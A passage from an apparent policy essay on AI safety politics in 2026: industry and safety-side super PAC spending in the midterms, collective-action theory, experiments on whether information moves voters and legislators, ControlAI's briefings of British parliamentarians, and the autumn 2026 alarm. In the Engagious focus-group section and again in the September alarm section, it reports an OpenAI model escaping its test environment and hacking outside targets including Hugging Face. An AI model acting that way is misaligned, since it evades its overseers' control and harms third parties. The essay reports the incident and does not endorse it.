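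Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money went to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The common description of Public First as Anthropic's super PAC is therefore only partly right.

The two networks fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a State Assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total for the race is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the networks spent on primaries that year.

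Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores, and another supporter of regulation won. Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost, so the race is weak evidence that money worked for either side. Legislators who watched it might still conclude that writing an AI safety law invites an expensive attack.

In the general election, AI groups spent much less on close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. These are some of the races in which AI money took a side, mostly from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

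| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's affiliates for Darline Graham, Republican (Stan) | Lost to Annie Andrews, Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers, Republican | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed, Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins, Republican | Lost to Troy Jackson, Democrat |
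| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First's network against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary; $612,000 against her in the general election from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Lost to Don Davis, Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First's network for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Lost to Shomari Figures, Democrat |

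White's figure for South Carolina is lower, at nearly $4.1 million, perhaps because it was published the morning after the election. Andrews had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost, and Public First had backed Marques. Democrats won control of Congress and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, so a Republican's defeat is weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

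A claim of a high success rate would be just as uninformative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose method the AI groups copied. Fairshake advertised victories in about 92% of its races, but its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favorites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Giving small sums to candidates who are sure to win raises the success rate and also rewards friendly incumbents.

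### How a few companies can block a popular law

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requiring outside audits would cost each of five AI developers $40 million a year and spare 250 million adults an average of $2 of harm each per year. The law would prevent $500 million of harm a year at a cost of $200 million. But each company has a reason to spend up to $40 million a year to stop it, while the average citizen has a reason to spend at most $2 a year to get it. Most citizens also leave the work to others, because the law would protect them whether or not they helped pass it.

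The costs of the law fall on a few companies, while its benefits are spread across the public. This imbalance does the most damage when few people are watching. When a committee chair quietly drops a bill, five companies will be annoyed if they learn that it might return, and almost nobody else hears about it. If millions of voters were following the bill, the chair would have to consider their anger too. Under this theory, companies should do best on technical details and in private negotiations, and worst in a public vote on a simple question.

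A local data center reverses the imbalance. Neighbors bear the noise and fear for their water and bills, while much of the benefit goes to AI users elsewhere. The neighbors are now the small group with a lot at stake, and they know one another. The developer also has a lot at stake, but in a ballot vote it has to spend its money persuading a majority of voters rather than a few officials. The same theory therefore explains both why data centers lost 40 of 41 local votes and why Congress has failed to pass rules that most people say they want.

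The recent history of AI law mostly fits this theory. The industry's biggest public defeat was the Senate's vote to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws, after governors and attorneys general had objected loudly. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act in negotiations that few voters probably followed. One difficulty for the theory is that AI companies do not all have the same interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders funded opposite sides, and a company that already does safety tests may gain from a law that requires its rivals to do them.

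### What the super PACs' defeats say about the theory

The November 2026 elections are strong evidence against the claim that AI companies can buy elections. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Olson's account requires only that the companies influence what legislators do in office when few voters are paying attention. A contribution to a safe incumbent's re-election may do that without changing the result.

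According to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), the super PACs tied to Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their ads largely avoided AI. Leading the Future may have doubted that voters agreed with it, but Public First's ads avoided AI too, even though polls show that voters share its general position. Perhaps both networks had concluded that voters cared more about other things.

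Candidates were much more willing to talk about data centers. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them, nearly five times the AI super PACs' total spending, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. As seeming close to the industry became a liability, Leading the Future moved its money to safe seats. Industry money seems to have had less influence once voters were paying attention, as the theory predicts, though the cost of the Bores race may also have discouraged the network.

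Companies also lobby legislators directly and must report their spending to Congress. For 2024, the year before Leading the Future existed, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic reported $720,000 and Meta about $24 million. These totals cover all the companies' lobbying, which for Meta includes much besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent little on lobbying compared with the sums that later went to super PACs, but a lobbyist can discuss a definition or a threshold with the staff drafting a bill, and election results don't measure that influence.

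The new Congress will provide a better test of the interest-group explanation. White argues that the crypto industry's power depended largely on legislators' fear of its money, and the same is presumably true of the AI groups that imitated it. If so, the AI groups' poor results should embolden some members to sponsor stricter bills or stop asking for weaker ones. The interest-group explanation will look weaker if members who received money from Leading the Future vote for stricter rules as often as similar members who did not. A difference in votes would prove little, however, if the money was going to members who already opposed regulation.

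### What the winners have promised

The clearest promises concern data centers and come from governors. Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, found that of the 34 winners the AP had called in governors' races, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Most winning candidates for Congress had taken similar positions.

Some of these positions are recent. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, a Democrat, at first opposed any moratorium but changed his mind under pressure from his Republican opponent. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Winners may drop positions they adopted during a campaign, but Crowley's case is encouraging in that he moved because opponents had made the issue a political liability,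 even though it was not voters' top concern.

Supporters of regulation also have evidence that the issue helped Democrats, although much of it comes from interested parties. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that Climate Power, an advocacy group, had found a 21-point advantage for Democrats on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points, despite having faced more than $64 million in crypto money. But the 21-point advantage doesn't measure how many people switched their vote because of data centers, and Democrats were winning in many places where data centers were not an issue.

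Fewer promises concern the AI models themselves, and these come mainly from individual candidates. El-Sayed, now Michigan's senator-elect, called AI the most important issue of the campaign and wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate it and a ban on superintelligence. Rutinel sponsored Colorado's comprehensive AI bill as a state legislator. Senators are already preparing bills for January, but Trump could veto them, and he defended data centers during the campaign (Levy, August 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*).

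State governments may act sooner. Democrats won a majority in at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, the first time they have held so many since before the 2010 elections. They also took full control of Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. No Republican governor or legislative majority can block an AI safety law in those five states, though industry lobbyists can still try to change its details.

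Two days after the election, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds data centers and asked lawmakers for clear rules. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, expects the winners to try to keep their promises and warns that towns will lose tax revenue. Crowley is considering requirements for developers to disclose their water and energy use, win local support before building and protect other customers from the cost of the developers' power. These requirements cover data centers, and developers could meet them without testing any AI models.

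## Studies of whether information moves citizens and lawmakers

The most direct way to test whether low awareness is what limits action on AI is to raise awareness and see what else changes. Researchers have tried this with lecture audiences, survey respondents and state legislators, but they have mostly measured what people believed afterward. The argument from the gap between public opinion and law is about whether people and legislatures then act.

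### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, responded to questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for about 35, and then took questions from the audience for 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

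The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer than before, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change. The results varied with how much people had already heard about the argument:

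| Heard before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their estimates most, as supporters of awareness campaigns would predict. But only fifteen people had heard just a little about the subject, and they were unusual newcomers. Their estimates before the talk were about as high as everyone else's, presumably because people who find the idea silly don't attend a talk about it. On a similar question in 2023, the median AI researcher answered 5%.

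The study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from politeness toward the speaker, who was still in the room. Forty people answered only the first survey, and people who weren't persuaded may have been more likely to leave early. Kestin and Soares did not ask about laws, voting or willingness to act. Their closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement had little room to grow and rose from 93% to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

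### What a message changes

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) addresses the Harvard study's main weakness by assigning participants at random. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short summaries that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content.

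The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale in the third experiment was not statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. These shifts are small and followed only brief reading. Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

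Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, headlines about existential risk lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the effect did not reappear in the third. The researchers also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI and whether they supported AI policies. Those outcomes are closer to politics, but in the article they analyze only beliefs about risks.

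Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, did look at policy. Participants saw appeals about AI's existential risk in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. Every version raised support for regulating AI compared with a control group. The fearful appeal raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. But the hopeful appeal raised support for regulation the most, because it also made people more confident that regulation would work. People who are already frightened may therefore need a reason to think a law would help.

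*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports message tests in which 1,063 respondents reacted least to existential risk and most to the effects of AI on jobs and children. The paper, whose authors want to mobilize the public, also tracks online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

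*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the messaging firm Engagious, also reports that actual harm persuaded focus groups more than warnings did. In July, the firm told participants that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

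Engagious also changed other parts of the script and gives no counts, so the comparison is only suggestive. The July groups are more useful for the argument from the gap, because participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If support for rules doesn't depend on believing in catastrophe, teaching people about that danger will do little to raise support, though it might still make them care more.

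### Heard of the rules, in favor of the rules

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) separates awareness from support more systematically, using telephone interviews with a probability sample of 1,506 people in Germany. The interviews date from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The paper fits a Bayesian network to the answers. This is a diagram whose arrows show which answers help to predict which others. If no arrow joins two answers, any link between them runs through the rest of the diagram.

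In this network, interest in AI points to having heard of the EU's rules. Having heard of them points to an opinion on whether they are strict enough, and that opinion points to support for legal requirements on AI. No arrow runs straight from having heard of the rules to supporting legal requirements. The researchers calculate how much of the variation in support each answer accounts for, with these results:

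| Answer | Share of variation in support |
|---|---|
| Opinion on whether the EU rules are strict enough | 32.9% |
| Voting intention | 13.4% |
| Having recently come across AI in the media | 12.3% |
| Having heard of the EU rules | 0.3% |

These percentages are best taken as relative sizes. The researchers define the measure as Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y), the share of the variance in answer Y that answer X explains, but the probabilities in the same paper imply only about 2% for media exposure and between 4% and 5% for the opinion on strictness. In both the reported and the implied figures, the share explained by having heard of the rules is close to zero.

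One reason is that support had little room to rise. Ninety percent of respondents wanted legal requirements, though only 23% had heard of the EU's. Support was 82% even among people who had not recently seen anything about AI in the media, compared with 92% among those who had.

Opinions of the EU rules varied more with worry about AI than with awareness of the rules. Among people who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. A single survey can't show whether the worry or the opinion came first, and having heard of a law is different from having heard of a danger. But the result fits the American polls, in which support for rules is high among people who know little about them.

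### What people think other people think

All of these studies told or asked people about AI. But people may hold back until a shared signal shows them what others think, as in the smoky room. If so, a campaign could matter without changing anyone's view of AI, by showing people how many others agree with them.

A pollster could test whether people misjudge public support for caution on AI by asking respondents how many others want slower development or stricter rules, then comparing the guesses with the real figures. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI in dozens of ways since 2023, but none seems to have published answers to this question. The closest is a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), in which half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, while nearly three-quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. The survey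 measured what people expect companies and governments to do, and someone can expect weak safeguards even if they know that most of the country agrees with them.

There is better data on climate change. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported the major climate policies, but the average guess at national support was between 37% and 43%. Most supporters of a popular policy therefore thought they were in the minority. The same may be true of AI, but climate policy has faced loud partisan opposition for decades, which could make opponents seem more numerous than they are, and AI divides the parties less.

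Correcting such a mistake can change what people do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. In a 2020 paper, they reported that telling a random half of participants the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%.

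The same design would suit AI. Researchers could ask people to guess the level of support for safety rules, tell a random half the actual figure, and then offer everyone an easy way to write to their representative. If the informed half wrote more often, it would be the first direct evidence that people's beliefs about what others think hold back action on AI. The experiment would not test common knowledge in the strict sense, because someone who learns privately that 80% agree doesn't learn that the 80% know it too. Testing that would require people to hear the figure together, for example at a public meeting.

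A cheaper first step might be to ask a language model to estimate how much public support people think there is for caution on AI. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that this worked for climate opinion, though researchers would have to check any estimate for AI against at least one real survey.

### What politicians think their voters want

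Politicians often misjudge their voters' opinions. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, used surveys that asked 3,765 American politicians about opinion in their own districts. In 2014, politicians of both parties thought the public was more conservative than it was, and Republicans made the largest errors. This seemed to be partly because Republican politicians hear disproportionately from conservative constituents.

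Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, found similar errors among senior congressional aides. Ninety-two percent of the aides they surveyed underestimated support for background checks on gun buyers in their own state or district. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information judged their constituents' opinions less accurately.

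Two field experiments tested whether better information about voters changes what legislators do, with conflicting results. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and sent the district results to a random half of the legislators. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 American legislators to look at data on opinion in their districts. Only 11% did, and those who looked were no more accurate about district opinion afterward.

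The results may differ because the studies covered different kinds of issues. New Mexico's legislators were about to vote on proposals, and presumably few of them knew their district's view. Kalla and Porter's data covered familiar national disputes, on which most politicians think they already know what their voters want. AI safety rules seem closer to the New Mexico case, because they are new and the parties' positions are not yet firm. An inexpensive experiment would be to send district-level polls on a specific bill to a random half of Congress shortly before a vote, but this is possible only if a bill comes to a vote.

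Accurate information about voters could also discourage a legislator from backing AI rules, because it would show that most voters want rules but few will vote on the issue. Nobody seems to have asked congressional aides how many of their constituents support AI safety rules, and aides may well underestimate that support. But the aides who left AI out of their top election issues in Punchbowl News' survey were roughly right about its importance to voters' choices.

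### Telling lawmakers about AI

In a survey of local American officials, conducted in 2022 and again in 2023 after ChatGPT had become famous, many felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A majority still supported government oversight. However, local officials have little power over AI developers, and supporting a rule in a survey doesn't commit them to act on it.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what gets state legislators' attention. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislators' offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some gave neither. The researchers recorded whether offices followed the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories and expert information both raised engagement, and stories did at least as well as expert information,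 even on a technical subject.

The experiment is the strongest evidence that information reaches lawmakers, because the researchers randomized what each office received. But clicks are weak evidence of how lawmakers will vote. The emails also went out before ChatGPT made AI a subject that offices heard about every day, so similar emails would probably stand out less now.

### Briefing British parliamentarians

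Advisers at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, meet lawmakers one-to-one to brief them on extinction risk and then ask them to sign a statement. One adviser, García Martínez (2025), describes the aim as building "common knowledge of AI risks" in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. About a third of the politicians she had briefed by May 2025 were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She had briefed more than 140 by the time of her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

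*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 forum post by lgonza, gives the fullest account of the results. Its two authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after the campaign began, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster. About three staff members, who started without contacts, had done most of the work. Of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they came to a meeting, about 48.5% signed.

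That rate covers only the politicians who agreed to a meeting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ControlAI invited 1,000 politicians, 160 came, and half of those signed. Then 8% of those invited would have signed. Nobody knows how the other 840 would have reacted, but politicians who decline a meeting about human extinction are probably harder to persuade than those who accept.

The rate also doesn't isolate the effect of information. Some politicians signed without any meeting, so some who signed after one would presumably have done so if ControlAI had simply asked. The group could test this at almost no cost by briefing a random half of the willing politicians now and the rest six months later, then comparing what each half said and did before the second round of briefings.

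The statement is also fairly easy to sign. It cites scientists and company leaders who have called the risk of extinction a global priority. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the party to keep a manifesto pledge. Still, 125 signatures from several parties are a real change on a subject that hardly any politician had publicly raised before.

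lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and ranks its speed at or near the top. Speed in collecting names is a poor guide to what follows, however. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign for a climate law, which 412 MPs backed and Parliament passed in 2008. The Big Ask also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organizations. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails, which produced perhaps five to ten signatures. Fortune (2026) gave the number of supporters as more than 125 at the end of July, so growth may have slowed after May.

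In March 2026, eleven MPs co-sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. They attached it to the cyber security bill, which the government itself amended after September's alarm, though not to allow shutdowns. The briefings may have helped establish the bill as a place for AI rules, but the evidence doesn't show whether ministers would have chosen it without them.

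### Knowledge, cover or incentives

Most people who brief officials think officials lack knowledge. ControlAI says that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. Soares and Yudkowsky similarly write in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on their book's website, that the major impediment is getting people to understand the threat. They quote more than a dozen statements by politicians as signs of progress.

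*The current bottleneck is political will*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, counts 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, up from a handful in early 2023. The author roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he had met at international forums had not reached even the first stage of taking the problem seriously. He thinks the beliefs of 100 to 1,000 people will decide how much political will there is.

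The essay is more pessimistic about single meetings than ControlAI's figures suggest. It cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, the most effective method of persuasion researchers have measured, moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. A minister's aide with twenty other priorities is unlikely to move further in half an hour. The essay proposes that officials hear the same point from several people who don't work together.

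Another view is that officials and experts know enough but do not feel safe speaking out. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of worrying about extinction teaches others that the worry is shameful. CeSIA's head gives the example of a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organizations. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on AI, but the submission named no specific risk because they feared officials would dismiss the whole letter. Like the students in the smoky room, each organization was being careful, and together they gave officials the impression that nobody was alarmed.

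The rival position is that lawmakers' incentives and the industry's power are the obstacles. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that elites and institutions decide low-salience issues, and that the technology lobby is strong among them. By lgonza's count, British ministers recorded 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is uneven because ControlAI mostly seeks out backbenchers, who don't have to disclose their meetings, but it does show that the industry has far more contact with the ministers who make decisions.

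Representative Ted Lieu is the usual example of a lawmaker who was aware of AI's risks but did not act. In 2023 he said that AI "freaked" him out, called for regulation and signed a public statement on extinction risk. A year later he co-chaired the House task force on AI and, according to a POLITICO report quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, was unconvinced that Congress must crack down on advanced models. He said he would need to know what threat or harm a law was trying to stop.

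Both sides can cite Lieu as evidence. He had plainly heard of the danger already, and lobbyists were arguing at the time that it was overblown. But he was asking for information, specifically an account of how harm would happen.

His co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said in the same report that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were really dangerous. Two years later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend models. New evidence about AI may have changed his mind, but the bill would also preempt state laws, as many in his party and the industry wanted.

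Lack of information and lack of incentive overlap as explanations for lawmakers' inaction because lobbying partly works by supplying information. The congressional aides who relied on business groups had the most distorted idea of their own voters' views, and an industry with hundreds of meetings can shape what ministers know as well as what they fear. But if lawmakers mainly lack information, those who are briefed should start taking political risks, such as voting against their party. If they mainly lack incentives, they should sign statements and speak in debates but avoid those risks. ControlAI's record so far consists mostly of statements, debates and an amendment by backbenchers, although few of its supporters have had a chance to cast a politically risky vote.

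### The alarm of September 2026

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge in public attention to AI risk in September 2026, which awareness campaigners had worked for. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Company leaders called publicly for a slowdown. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit.

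The polls that followed showed little change. In late September, 64% answered "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll, which was within the range of polls earlier that year. In October, at most about 2% of voters in the Economist/YouGov poll named AI as the country's most important problem, and in November 1% told Cygnal that it had driven their vote. Salience had more room to rise than concern about the pace of AI did, but it stayed close to zero.

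Politicians reacted much more. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due by 1 October, and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a bipartisan briefing for colleagues and introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. Ten House members asked their leaders for immediate votes, and by November AI was an issue in the contest for the Senate Democratic leadership. But Congress passed no frontier safety bill.

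Much of that activity came from people who were already concerned. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had been holding hearings on AI together since 2023, and Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced their bill in July. The alarm seems to have given them an opportunity to act more than new information, which fits the view that officials need political cover. Determining whether it also persuaded other members would require a list of those who first spoke about the danger that autumn.

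The case also does not show which event had the effect. Coxon's resignation, the company leaders' statements and the Hugging Face attack all reached the public within about two months. Hawley's letter was about the attack. Engagious' August focus groups suggest that an actual incident persuades people whom warnings do not, but most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face attack until a moderator told them about it. The resignation may have mattered because it drew attention to an attack people had missed.

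Ten weeks is also too short to detect an effect on legislation. At the usual rate, a proposal with 80% support has a little under a 3% chance of taking effect in any ten weeks. If the alarm had tripled that rate, the chance would still have been only about 8%, so the proposal would most likely have failed to take effect in that time, as happened.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Five months later, President Biden ordered companies to report their safety tests. The warnings were louder in 2026, but the president opposed regulation, so no such order followed.
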